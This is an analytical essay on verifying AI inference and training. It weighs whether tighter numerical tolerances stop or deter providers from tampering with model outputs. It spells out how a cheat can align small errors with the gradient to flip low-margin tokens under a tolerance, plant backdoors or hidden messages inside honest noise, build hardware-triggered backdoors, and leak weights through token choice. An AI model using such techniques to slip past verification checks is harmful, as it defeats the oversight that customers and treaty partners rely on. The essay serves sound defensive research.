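# What a tighter numerical tolerance buys against tampering with AI models

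## Why verifiers accept results that do not match exactly

In AI verification, one party, the *prover*, runs a model and reports a result. Another party, the *verifier*, checks whether that result came from the model, input and settings that the prover names. The question comes up whenever somebody else owns the computer, as with most use of large language models. A customer sends text to a company's servers and receives text back, but cannot see what ran in between.

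Model serving does go wrong. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi K2 model, compared the companies that serve it to customers and found that some reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version, on a rough measure of how the model calls software tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed a bug that had degraded its own service for weeks before anyone noticed. Governments may need the same kind of check when the stakes are higher. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers rival states that have agreed to restrain AI development and must each convince the other of what their chips are computing.

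The obvious way for a verifier to check a model's output is to run the computation again. A model consists of a long list of numbers, its *weights*, which are fixed after training, and a recipe of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. With the same weights, input and recipe, the verifier should get the same numbers as the prover, but the two sets usually differ slightly. Innocent differences, caused by rounding, hardware or software, are called *honest noise*. To allow for it, many checks accept any result within a *tolerance*, the largest gap allowed between the two parties' numbers. A dishonest prover can therefore get a tampered result accepted if it stays within the tolerance. How much a verifier gains by shrinking the tolerance depends first on the source and size of the noise.

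### Why two correct runs disagree

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, illustrates this with a format that holds three decimal digits. In that format, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, has five digits and is rounded to three.

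Such losses make the order of a sum matter. Take 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20. A program that adds the first two and then the third gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10^20. A program that adds the second and third first gets 0, then adds 0.1 and reports 0.1. Neither program has a bug. Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the numbers differently can change the result.

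A language model does little else but add. Most of its work is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the resulting matrix is a sum of many products, often thousands. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models, split such a sum among many cores and then combine the pieces, so the order of addition depends on how the split goes. Several things affect it:

- **Batch size.** A server groups requests that arrive together and processes them as one batch. The fastest way to split the sums depends on how many requests the batch holds.
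- **Kernel.** A kernel is the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Libraries hold many kernels for the same multiplication, with different splits.
- **GPU type.** Each generation of chip has its own circuits for matrix work. On an NVIDIA A100, Cankaya notes, one such unit sums eight products at a time with a running total, in an order that software cannot change.
- **Library version.** An update can change which kernel runs for a matrix of a given shape.

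Batch size is the least intuitive of these and, for a customer, probably the most important. Thinking Machines found that the noise in language models comes mainly from changes in server load. The load determines how many other requests share a batch with a customer's, and the rounding changes with the size of the batch, although no information passes between the requests. The noise used to be commonly blamed on GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which changes the order in which the parts of a sum are added. But when Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one GPU, it got the same bits every time. *LLM-42* (2026) traces the effect of batch size through the normalisation steps between a model's layers, where small drifts carry over from one layer to the next.

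*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds finer causes to the list, such as the block size inside a kernel. All of these causes are part of the set-up, so a verifier who knew and copied every one could often reproduce the prover's bits exactly, as Cankaya did. Most verifiers lack that information or the same hardware, so they have to tolerate the numerical noise.

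### How large honest noise is

The natural measure of rounding error is the *unit roundoff*, *u*, the largest relative error that a single rounded operation can introduce. A computed sum or product equals the exact one times (1 + δ), where δ lies between −*u* and *u*. FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, has *u* = 2^-24, or about 0.00000006. BF16, a 16-bit format that developers favour for language models because it halves memory traffic, has *u* = 2^-8, or about 0.004. One BF16 rounding can therefore introduce a relative error 65,536 times as large as one FP32 rounding can.

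Rounding errors accumulate over a long sum. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, use the standard worst-case bound, in which a chain of *k* additions can be off by at most *ku*/(1 − *ku*) times the sum of the absolute values of the terms. For about 4,096 terms in FP32, that factor is 2.4 × 10^-4. *TAO* also gives a probabilistic version of the bound, which grows with the square root of *k* because rounding errors partly cancel. For the same sum, it gives a factor of about 1.5 × 10^-5 with more than 99.9% confidence. In BF16, the worst-case formula doesn't apply at this length, because it requires *ku* to be below 1 and *ku* is about 16.

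GPUs avoid that problem by keeping the running total in FP32 and rounding to BF16 only when they store the result. Two totals that differ in the seventh digit will nearly always round to the same BF16 number. Occasionally they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the stored numbers differ by a whole BF16 step, which is 0.4 to 0.8% of their value. That difference carries into the next layer's input.

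Measurements of FP32 noise agree fairly well. Yao and colleagues found typical differences of 10^-6 to 10^-5 per operator (one step of the model, such as a matrix multiplication) across several types of GPU, with no steady growth from the first layers to the last. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues fed identical inputs to NVIDIA's standard library on the A100, L40S and H100 in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). None of their seven test shapes produced the same bits on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output entries differed, and the largest differences ranged from 2.7 × 10^-7 to 4.9 × 10^-6 of the output's scale. They put this four orders of magnitude below BF16 rounding noise.

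Other honest changes can alter the results far more, though the size of the difference varies. Cankaya ran the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 on A100 GPUs under four versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform, and compared the *hidden states*, the vectors of intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer, between pairs of versions. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1 they differed by 1 to 5%, measured as the length of the difference divided by the length of the vector, and the error built up with depth. Between versions 12.8 and 12.9 they were identical bit for bit. Cankaya's rough ranking of causes puts number format first, ahead of the attention code, the GPU model and the batch size. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system for auditing outsourced AI work, described in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, and saw the recomputation error fall by three to four orders of magnitude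 when they changed the number format from BF16 to FP32.

These small numerical differences would not trouble a user if they never changed the text. A language model writes by giving every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) a score, called the *logit*. Under greedy decoding, it picks the token with the highest score. The *margin* is the gap between that score and another token's, and noise changes the text only where the margin is very small. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives this as the reason why the same prompt can produce different text when run alone and in a batch.

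Small margins are fairly common in long answers. Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding, asking it to describe Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After a split like that, the texts drift further apart because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

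*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied GPU type, GPU count and batch size over 12 settings. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens in BF16, while the variation nearly vanished in FP32. A verifier who required identical text would therefore reject many honest provers. Verifiers usually avoid this by running the prover's text back through the model and checking each token in its place, so that one mismatch does not affect later comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues find that over 98% of tokens match when both sides also use the same sampling seed.

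### Where the threshold comes from

Karvonen and colleagues treat the check as a statistical test. The verifier starts by assuming that the prover followed the agreed specification and that noise explains any discrepancy. It computes a score *S* for how far the prover's output lies from the recomputed one, and flags the output if *S* exceeds a threshold τ. To find τ, the verifier first collects scores from known honest runs on trusted hardware.

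The check can reject an honest result, which is a *false alarm*, or accept a dishonest one, which is a *miss*. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires less noise or a measurement that separates honest from dishonest runs more sharply. Karvonen and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate at 1% and then measure how much cheating the test catches.

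Other designers set the tolerance by rule of thumb. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses twice the largest discrepancy seen in clean runs. Yao and colleagues calibrate a separate tolerance for each operator. They run sample inputs on several GPUs, take the largest differences between any two, and multiply them by three.

Verifiers need some margin like the one these multipliers provide to limit false alarms. Suppose a verifier has *n* honest runs and sets τ at the largest score among them. If the next honest run is statistically like the others, it has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of exceeding τ and raising a false alarm. With 50 calibration runs, that chance is about 2%, and in a model with hundreds of operators, each one is another chance for a false alarm.

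With the margin in place, Yao and colleagues saw no false alarms in 1,000 honest inputs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At a million checks a day, that rate would put 3,000 honest results under suspicion. The calibration also covers only the conditions that were sampled, so a verifier who set τ before a software update like Cankaya's, from 11.8 to 12.1, might reject every honest run after it.

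The threshold also depends on which runs count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different GPU types, the accepted band widened. For one of their models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it widened so much that their standard score missed a slightly raised temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is) and a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens. The score detected both when prover and verifier used matching hardware. Honest runs with one software package produced as much noise as compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, a change they wanted the test to catch, so they left that package out of the main pool. Statistics could not settle that choice, which was a judgement about how much variation a customer should accept.

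A verifier can estimate the false-alarm rate by running honest computations, but the miss rate depends on what the cheat does. A cheat who knows the tolerance τ can choose a deviation just below it. A reported miss rate therefore applies only to the particular cheats considered.

### Where a tolerance can sit

The weights that a model uses to answer questions need no tolerance, because they are a file and copying a file involves no arithmetic. The prover can publish a *commitment*, a cryptographic hash of the weights, and changing one bit of the file changes the hash. Yao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both rely on this.

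A matching hash does not show that the prover loaded that file, however. To check this, the verifier recomputes the *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for a given input, and the final logits. These can differ from the prover's values even when the prover is honest, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Jin and colleagues therefore run two checks on each audited piece of work. They compare hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the stored records, then repeat the computation to see whether its results are within the tolerance of those records. The tolerance on activations thus indirectly limits how far the weights actually used can differ from the committed ones.

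Training is a harder case because the weights are the result of a computation. Training adjusts them in many small steps, each starting from the output of the last. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that someone who follows a published recipe exactly still ends up with slightly different weights. A verifier who repeats the training therefore normally needs a tolerance on the weights too. Jin and colleagues measure the gap as a relative error, the length of the difference between the two sets of weights divided by the length of the expected set. This error grows with the number of layers and steps that the verifier replays in one go. No tolerance is needed if training produces the same bits on any supported machine, as it does for the 1.6-billion-parameter model that Donaghy and colleagues trained.

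A deviation that the verifier accepts during training stays in the weights and can affect every answer the model gives from then on, while one accepted at inference affects only one answer. If the prover then commits to those weights, later checks against the hash will confirm the tampered version.

### What the prover wants

Cheating provers have broadly two aims, and a tolerance works differently against each.

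Some providers tamper with models to save money. Yao and colleagues list the usual methods, which are using a smaller model than the one promised, lowering the numerical precision, or stopping the computation after fewer layers. In fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a customer's data), a provider can similarly skip some of the work. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the main economic incentive is to cheat on the model's forward pass, the computation from input to logits, because it accounts for nearly all of the cost.

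A prover who substitutes a model that needs less compute has little control over the resulting error. The substitute gives different numbers nearly everywhere, and Yao and colleagues expect the errors from model swaps and undeclared cuts in precision to far exceed even their loose worst-case bounds. Faking the right activations would save no compute, since the prover would have to run the full model to obtain them. To catch this kind of tampering, the tolerance has to be smaller than the error of the least compute-intensive substitute worth using, and tightening it further makes little difference.

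Other provers want to change what the model does. Yao and colleagues mention doctored advertising data that sends adverts to the wrong products. Jin and colleagues worry about biases and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), and Cankaya about secret messages in a model's ordinary output. Such a prover can run the correct model in full and then add a small deviation of its own design. Because of this possibility, *Hawkeye* (2026) objects that tolerances justified as "small enough" come with no formal guarantee, and that a malicious provider might hide harmful changes in the noise.

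The deviation can be small and isolated. One flipped token may be enough if it is the right token, and the prover can wait for a place where the margin is small. Donaghy and colleagues note that in training, a few data points can plant a backdoor. A tolerance that rules out every cheaper model can still be too loose to stop this second kind of prover, whose success depends on how the tolerance compares with the margin at the one token the prover wants to change.

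## The case that a tighter tolerance buys little

Tightening the tolerance is unlikely to do much to stop a prover from changing one chosen token. The aim is to leave no room for a large enough deviation, but the tolerance soon reaches the level of numerical noise in honest computation and can't shrink further. A deliberately chosen deviation also has far more effect than a random one of the same size, and nobody knows a size below which deviations are harmless.

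### Honest noise sets a floor

A tolerance covers the noise that honest provers produce plus some slack that the designer adds. The verifier can remove the slack, but if the tolerance falls below the noise level, honest provers start to fail the check, while a cheat can still use whatever tolerance remains. Yao and colleagues set their tolerance at three times the largest honest difference, so removing the slack would tighten their check only threefold and cause more false alarms.

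Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) face the same constraint in *VeriLLM*, a protocol that lets strangers on a network run a language model for one another and check each other's work. They consider exact comparison infeasible across mixed hardware, so they calibrate acceptance thresholds on real GPUs. The noisiest honest machines on such a network limit how strict the check can be.

The same trade-off appears when a verifier compares text. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) reports a test in which a language model answered each of 30 questions three times. The test used half of the questions to choose a similarity threshold and the other half to evaluate it. On the second half, the threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 mismatched pairs, and no threshold would have separated the two groups perfectly. The mismatched pairs were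 easy to reject because they were answers to different questions. An otherwise honest answer with one altered fact would be much harder to distinguish from an honest repeat.

Honest noise is also largest on the tokens that a small deviation could change. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips and measured how much each token's probability varied when they changed the other prompts in the batch. The variation was substantial for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. The formula that turns logits into probabilities partly explains this. A small shift Δ in one token's logit changes its probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, which approaches zero as *p* nears 0 or 1. A verifier could therefore set a very tight tolerance on the tokens that the model is sure about without rejecting honest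 provers, but a small deviation could not have changed those tokens anyway. The tolerance has to stay wide on the contested tokens, which a small deviation could change.

The best reply is that the floor on the tolerance can be lowered. Cooper and colleagues measured how far the gap between the top two logits moves when the same model runs on a different type of GPU. In BF16 the gap typically moved by 0.063 nats, the natural unit for logit gaps. A token that leads by that much is about 6.5% more likely than its rival. In FP32 the gap moved by only 0.00002 to 0.00004 nats, depending on the pair of GPUs. If the verifier can require FP32, the tolerance on that gap can shrink more than a thousandfold with no increase in false alarms.

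Meeting such a requirement takes more memory and time. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that running a model entirely in FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Cooper and colleagues summarise the same study, which covers 12 settings, under another title. Storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 only for the arithmetic saves about a third of the memory. Cooper and colleagues then sped up that hybrid by a factor of 1.17 to 3.1.

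Controlling the set-up more closely can also help, without changing the number format. In the question-answering test, fixing the exact prompt cut false rejections from 15.6% to 2.2%. Some designs also have more slack than others. Yao and colleagues found that thresholds based on measured noise were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than theoretical worst-case bounds, so a verifier who starts from those bounds can tighten the threshold a lot. The noise floor is a strong argument against lowering the threshold and changing nothing else, but a much weaker one if the verifier can dictate how the prover computes.

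### Noise is undirected and tampering is chosen

Even at the tightest workable tolerance, a cheat can change a result more than honest errors of the same size do. Honest errors push the result up and down more or less at random and largely cancel, but a cheat can make every error push the same way.

The size of this advantage follows from a short calculation. Take a quantity that the cheat wants to move, such as the gap between two tokens' logits. In the last step of a typical language model, this gap depends linearly on the final hidden state, a vector of *n* numbers *h*₁ to *h*ₙ:

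gap = *g*₁*h*₁ + *g*₂*h*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*h*ₙ

The coefficients *g*₁ to *g*ₙ come from the weights. Together they form the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the gap changes with each entry of the hidden state. Suppose the tolerance allows each entry to move by at most *e*. If entry *i* moves by *d*ᵢ, the gap changes by

*D* = *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*d*ₙ

To model noise, let each *d*ᵢ be +*e* or −*e* with equal probability, independently of the others. The average of *D* is zero, and the average of *D*² is *e*²(*g*₁² + … + *g*ₙ²) because the cross terms average to zero. The typical size of *D* is the square root of that second average, which is *e* times the *2-norm* of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

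A cheat who knows the weights can instead give each *d*ᵢ the same sign as *g*ᵢ. Every term in the sum is then positive, and *D* equals *e*(|*g*₁| + … + |*g*ₙ|), which is *e* times the *1-norm* (the sum of the absolute values). No other choice within the tolerance moves the gap further.

The cheat's advantage is therefore the 1-norm divided by the 2-norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most √*n*, which it reaches when all the entries of the gradient have the same size. It falls to 1 only when a single entry is nonzero. The upper limit is 64 for *n* = 4,096, a common length for a hidden state, and 1,000 for a million perturbed numbers. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 0.8√*n*, or 51 for 4,096 numbers.

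Because *e* multiplies both results, shrinking it leaves the ratio alone. Here are the figures for 4,096 entries whose gradient values all have size 0.1:

| Allowed change per entry (*e*) | Typical shift from random signs | Shift from chosen signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0064 nats | 0.41 nats | 64 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0032 nats | 0.20 nats | 64 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00064 nats | 0.041 nats | 64 |

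A token that leads by 0.1 nats keeps its lead under honest noise at all three tolerances. An attacker who chooses the signs of the errors can overturn that lead when *e* is 0.001 or 0.0005, but not when *e* is 0.0001. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 therefore protects the token, but only if honest noise is low enough to allow that tolerance.

Yao and colleagues' worst-case rounding bound for a sum of 4,096 terms is about 16 times their probabilistic bound because of the same square root. Rounding errors in an honest computation almost never come near the worst case, but a cheater can construct errors that reach it.

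If noise typically moves the gap by 0.063 nats, as Cooper and colleagues' BF16 measurements suggest, a cheat with an advantage of 64 could move it by about 4 nats without exceeding the size of honest noise. That is the median margin of the least confident of their three models, so the cheat might change about half of that model's tokens. This is a rough upper figure that assumes independent errors, a linear response and a check that looks only at the size of each error.

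The best reply is to reject that last assumption, since a verifier can check more than size. For each operator, Yao and colleagues record percentiles of the honest error, from the smallest differences to the largest, and cap each one separately. A cheat who moves every number by the maximum would produce a median error as large as the biggest one, which honest runs don't do. To pass, the cheat has to leave most numbers nearly untouched, and in Yao and colleagues' own tests no attack got past the caps. The caps leave less room for tampering, but they apply to absolute errors, so the cheat keeps the advantage of choosing each error's sign.

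A verifier can remove that advantage by measuring the quantity the cheat is meant to change. If the verifier recomputes the logit gap, it can require the prover's gap to differ from its own by no more than honest gaps do. The 4,096 errors that were too small to notice individually then show up as one large error. This works well for final logits, because the verifier can compare all of them. It works less well for weights, because a change to the weights might matter only for an input the verifier never tries.

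Random tests offer a partial substitute. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* describes a check on the exponentials inside a model's attention step. The verifier combines the errors using random coefficients and compares the result with a tolerance ε′. If the random quantity has standard deviation σ′, the chance that *k* independent comparisons all miss a real error is at most (2Φ(ε′/σ′) − 1)^*k*, where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With ten comparisons, this bound is about 2% for a tolerance equal to σ′ and about 1 in 100 billion for a tolerance a tenth as large, so a tighter tolerance greatly improves detection in this design. Two or more errors may still cancel in the combination, and the verifier has to repeat the check with new coefficients to reduce that separate chance. The test also cannot flag a deviation as small as honest rounding.

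Persistent tampering is easier to catch because evidence accumulates. Over *m* tokens, a steady bias adds up in proportion to *m*, while independent noise grows only with √*m*. Within 300 tokens, the test that Karvonen and colleagues built distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from an honest one with an AUC above 0.999, meaning a compressed run would almost always score as more suspicious than an honest run. *IMMACULATE* (2026) similarly argues, in the context of auditing, that pure numerical error, measured against an idealised full-precision run, should have a stable and predictable distribution, while a substituted or heavily compressed model leaves a structured deviation that stands out.

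These results concern provers who save money on every token. A prover who changes one token in one answer leaves almost nothing to accumulate.

### Nobody knows a harmless size

Even if the verifier could set any tolerance, it would need to know how small a deviation must be before it can no longer cause harmful behaviour. Mathematical bounds on sensitivity might give that threshold for a particular network and input, but nobody knows a general one. Studies of honest noise suggest that a general threshold is hard to find because even tiny, unintended changes alter what models write.

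Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of problems, using greedy decoding on three types of GPU. In BF16, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31 to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the problem set. In FP32 the figure was at most 0.51%, but it was not always zero. They also measured 2.6 million token margins, which explain the remaining differences. The models were usually confident, with median margins of 4 to 19 nats, but about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1 nats, and roughly 1 in 10,000 had one below 0.001. In this low range, the share of tokens that noise can flip is proportional to the noise, so cutting the noise by a factor of ten cuts the flips by a factor of ten but never eliminates them. Cooper and colleagues conclude that no precision short of exactness is safe.

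In one of their cases, they had replaced the matrix multiplications with versions that give the same bits on every GPU, and only one problem's output still differed between GPUs. A difference of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the first attention layer on one GPU grew through later layers and flipped a token whose two leading candidates were exactly tied on that GPU. This was one flip in 381,426 tokens, and the final answer to the problem was the same on all three GPUs.

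Most changes of wording are similarly harmless. Yuan and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 500 mathematics problems under various settings. More than 90% of its answers diverged at some point in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. Yet the standard deviation of its score across the 12 BF16 settings was only about one percentage point. The 9% variation that Cooper and colleagues cite came from the same model on a contest with just 30 problems, so it amounts to fewer than three problems. The two models Yuan and colleagues tested that did not write out long chains of reasoning had standard deviations below 2 points on that contest.

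Changes to safety behaviour are rarer still. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching alone can change a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. Automated scoring of three small models flagged 63 candidate changes. One person reviewed them manually and judged 17 genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. A larger study of 15 models found rates from zero to 2.39%, with batching turning 159 answers into refusals and 81 refusals into answers.

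Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspicious cases from the small models. The outcome changed in 22 of them with ordinary serving software, and in none with kernels whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size. That links the changes to the rounding that the tolerance has to allow for an honest prover. They were accidental, but a prover trying to cause such changes could choose the prompts and the direction.

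An attacker does not need to tamper with the run. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can build a model's weights so that ordinary numerical differences between GPUs change its predictions. A tolerance on the run does not address this, because the prover computes with the committed weights and the numbers differ by no more than they would between honest runs.

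The best reply to this third argument relies on Cooper and colleagues' proportionality rule, which implies that flips never quite stop but that each reduction in noise protects more tokens. With FP32 noise of about 0.00004 nats and the full 64-fold advantage, the cheat can move a gap by about 0.0023 nats, and only one to four tokens in 10,000 have a margin that small. A cheat who adjusts a million numbers has an advantage of 1,000 and could flip between 0.2% and 0.6% of tokens. These figures are rough and rest on the same assumptions as the BF16 estimate of half of all tokens, but the difference between the formats is large.

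Even those figures count tokens that could change to the runner-up, which is often harmless, like the "New York City" that replaced "Queens, New York" in the Thinking Machines experiment. A cheat who wants a particular harmful word has to overcome the margin between the top token and that word, which is usually larger. A cheat who needs to change one specific answer is also limited to the margins in that answer. An example of harm from a tiny deviation shows that the deviation was large enough for one token in one model. Whether a harmful change fits within a tolerance depends on the margin, the cheat's advantage and the tolerance, and in FP32 most tokens have margins far too large for the cheat to overcome.

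## The case that a tighter tolerance deters cheating

A verifier can discourage tampering without making it impossible. Most provers have a contract, a reputation or a treaty to lose, and they won't exploit a gap in the checks if they risk more than they gain. A tighter tolerance is therefore useful if it makes cheating harder to do or to explain away, even though small enough deviations still pass.

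### Provers who fear exposure

Cryptographers call such a party a *covert adversary*. Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea in 2007, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, because the two usual models of a dishonest party fit few real cases. A *semi-honest* party follows its instructions but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may do anything, and protocols that withstand it were seldom fast enough to use. Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies and governments that may well cheat but can't risk the embarrassment of being caught. The rival states that Cankaya considers are covert adversaries too, since they comply only where they expect a false claim to be detected.

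The definition measures the risk of exposure by a *deterrence factor* ε. When a party cheats successfully, the honest parties must detect it with a probability of at least ε, although the cheating may still do damage in that run. The probability is per attempt, because a party that cheats in one run out of a hundred has at most a 1% chance of being caught in any given run. In Aumann and Lindell's own protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, so a single faulty copy is caught half the time. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to nine in ten.

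A verifier who re-runs a random sample of a prover's results does much the same, except that its check has a tolerance and can miss tampering. Tightening the tolerance raises the risk for a covert prover, and it reduces the deviation the prover can use by a larger factor than the tolerance itself. Suppose honest differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a cheating prover adds a fixed deviation on top. To keep the chance of an alarm at 1%, that deviation has to be about 2.3σ below the tolerance. A tolerance of 10σ therefore allows a deviation of 7.7σ, while a tolerance of 4σ allows only 1.7σ. Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 2.5 reduces the usable deviation by a factor of 4.6, and honest provers still set off the alarm in only about 3 of every 100,000 checks. Even at a 1% risk per check, a prover checked on 100 tampered results has a 63% chance of setting off at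 least one alarm.

This works only if the prover can't predict the noise. Cankaya's experiments suggest that the prover often can, because the same hardware and software produce the same rounding every time. A prover that knows the verifier's set-up could compute the difference in advance and use the whole tolerance. The verifier would have to keep its set-up secret or vary it.

The prover must also not know which results the verifier will check. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to arrange this when the parties distrust each other's hardware. All traffic from the prover's machines passes through a device that records commitments to it. After that, the verifier picks an output at random and asks the prover to show that a permitted computation predicts it well. The paper includes a plan for a prototype but no measurements yet.

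A prover that runs a language model still has the advantage of seeing each prompt before deciding whether to cheat, so it can behave honestly until a prompt is worth the risk. The stronger versions of Aumann and Lindell's definition rule this out by requiring a party to decide before it sees the other side's inputs, since some inputs make cheating more worthwhile.

### How large the penalty has to be

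In TAO, a protocol by Yao and colleagues, the prover puts down a deposit. If the prover loses a dispute, it pays a set penalty from that deposit. Users' fees pay for random audits, and volunteers may re-run any claim (one reported result) in the hope of winning a share of the penalty.

Let *s* be the share of claims that somebody examines, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A cheating prover then pays the penalty with probability

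*d* = *s*(1 − *m*)

An honest prover earns its fee, less the full cost of the computation, less *f* times the penalty *S* for the times when the check wrongly condemns it. A prover that uses a cheaper model saves an amount *c* on the computation but loses *d* times *S* on average. Honesty pays better if

*S* > *c* / (*d* − *f*)

The table sets the saving *c* to 1, so that the penalty is a multiple of what the prover gains by cheating once.

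| Share of claims examined | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cheat's chance of paying | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99 | 0 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 0 | 4.995% | about 20 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0 | 5% | 20 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 4% | 4.995% | about 100 |

Tightening the tolerance until the miss rate falls from 0.5 to 0.001 halves the penalty needed to deter cheating, and so does doubling the supervision. Extra supervision will often cost less. Yao and colleagues expect the cost of audits to grow in proportion to the share of claims audited, so going from 5% to 10% means re-running about 5% more of the work, whereas switching from BF16 to FP32 roughly doubled running time in tests by Yuan and colleagues. Tightening helps much more when the check initially misses almost all tampering. Moving the miss rate from 0.99 to 0.5 divides the penalty by 50,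 while raising supervision from 5% to every claim would divide it by only 20.

In the last row, the tighter check also wrongly flags 4% of honest claims. The penalty rises to about 100, and an honest prover loses 4 per claim on average, four times what a cheat would have saved, so few honest providers would stay in the market.

That row depends heavily on one modeling choice, though. Yao and colleagues deduct the false-alarm cost from every claim, examined or not, but penalize a cheating prover only on examined claims. This is right if *f* is the share of all claims that end in a wrongful penalty. If *f* is instead the share of *checks* that raise a false alarm, an honest prover faces the penalty with probability *sf*, or 0.2%. The penalty then needs to be only about 21, and the honest prover loses about 0.04 per claim. This second reading seems more natural for a tolerance. Under it, false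 alarms barely affect the prover's incentives, and their main harm is that they make an alarm weaker evidence of cheating.

The miss rate also affects whether volunteers check claims. A volunteer who re-runs a claim pays for the computation and earns something only on finding fraud. Suppose re-running costs 1, the penalty is 20 and the volunteer gets half of it. Checking claims at random then breaks even if one claim in ten is fraudulent, or one in five if the check misses half of all frauds. A working deterrent would keep fraud far below either rate, so volunteers would lose money on average and random audits would have to supply nearly all of the supervision. The penalty also cannot exceed the deposit that the prover made with TAO.

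### Provers who gain more than the fee

The formula above describes a prover that cheats to save computation. Yao and colleagues treat targeted tampering separately, with a payoff equal to the fee minus the cost of the attack. This payoff includes no penalty and no gain beyond the fee. They say an effective attack costs far more than the fee, so nobody would try one.

TAO reports that its own attacks failed against its measured thresholds. That is good evidence that such attacks are hard, but it doesn't show what a successful one would cost or what it would be worth to the attacker. The fee may be a fair guide to that worth for a commercial provider, but not for a state that wants to corrupt a rival's system or a saboteur inside the provider's company, because neither cares about the fee.

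Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, give a condition that covers such provers. Let *U*ₕ be what a party gets from behaving honestly, *U*𝒸 what it gets from cheating successfully, and *U*𝒻 what it gets if the others catch it. Honesty is the better choice if

ε > (*U*𝒸 − *U*ₕ) / (*U*𝒸 − *U*𝒻)

A provider that gains 1 by cheating and loses 19 on exposure is deterred only if ε, its chance of being caught, exceeds 1/20, or 5%, which matches TAO's formula with no false alarms. A state that values success at 1,000 and exposure at −100 will cheat unless ε exceeds 91%. Five per cent supervision won't deter it, and neither will full supervision with a miss rate of 0.5, which catches it only half the time. The verifier would have to examine nearly everything and bring the miss rate below 9%. Because supervision can't go above 100%, increasing it can't substitute for a tighter tolerance against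 a prover with this much at stake.

Even then, the argument assumes that the check can detect the tampering. If the deviation fits comfortably inside the tolerance, the miss rate is close to 1 and penalties deter almost nothing. The only deterrent left is the difficulty of finding a deviation that fits. In the previous section's rough estimate for FP32, between one and four tokens in 10,000 had margins small enough for a cheat to overturn. A prover serving customers all day would not wait long for one, since it would appear every 2,500 to 10,000 tokens, or once in a handful of long answers. The tighter tolerance therefore does little to hinder a saboteur who would accept any damage, but one who needs a particular wrong answer to a particular question may never get the chance.

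An attacker who needs many deviations is in a much worse position, even with ample resources. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has taken over a company's servers and wants to steal the model's weights by encoding them in the choice of tokens in its ordinary answers. The attacker can send nothing at a position where the check accepts only one token, and at most log₂3, or about 1.6 bits, where it accepts three. A tighter tolerance reduces how much the attacker can send because the check accepts fewer tokens.

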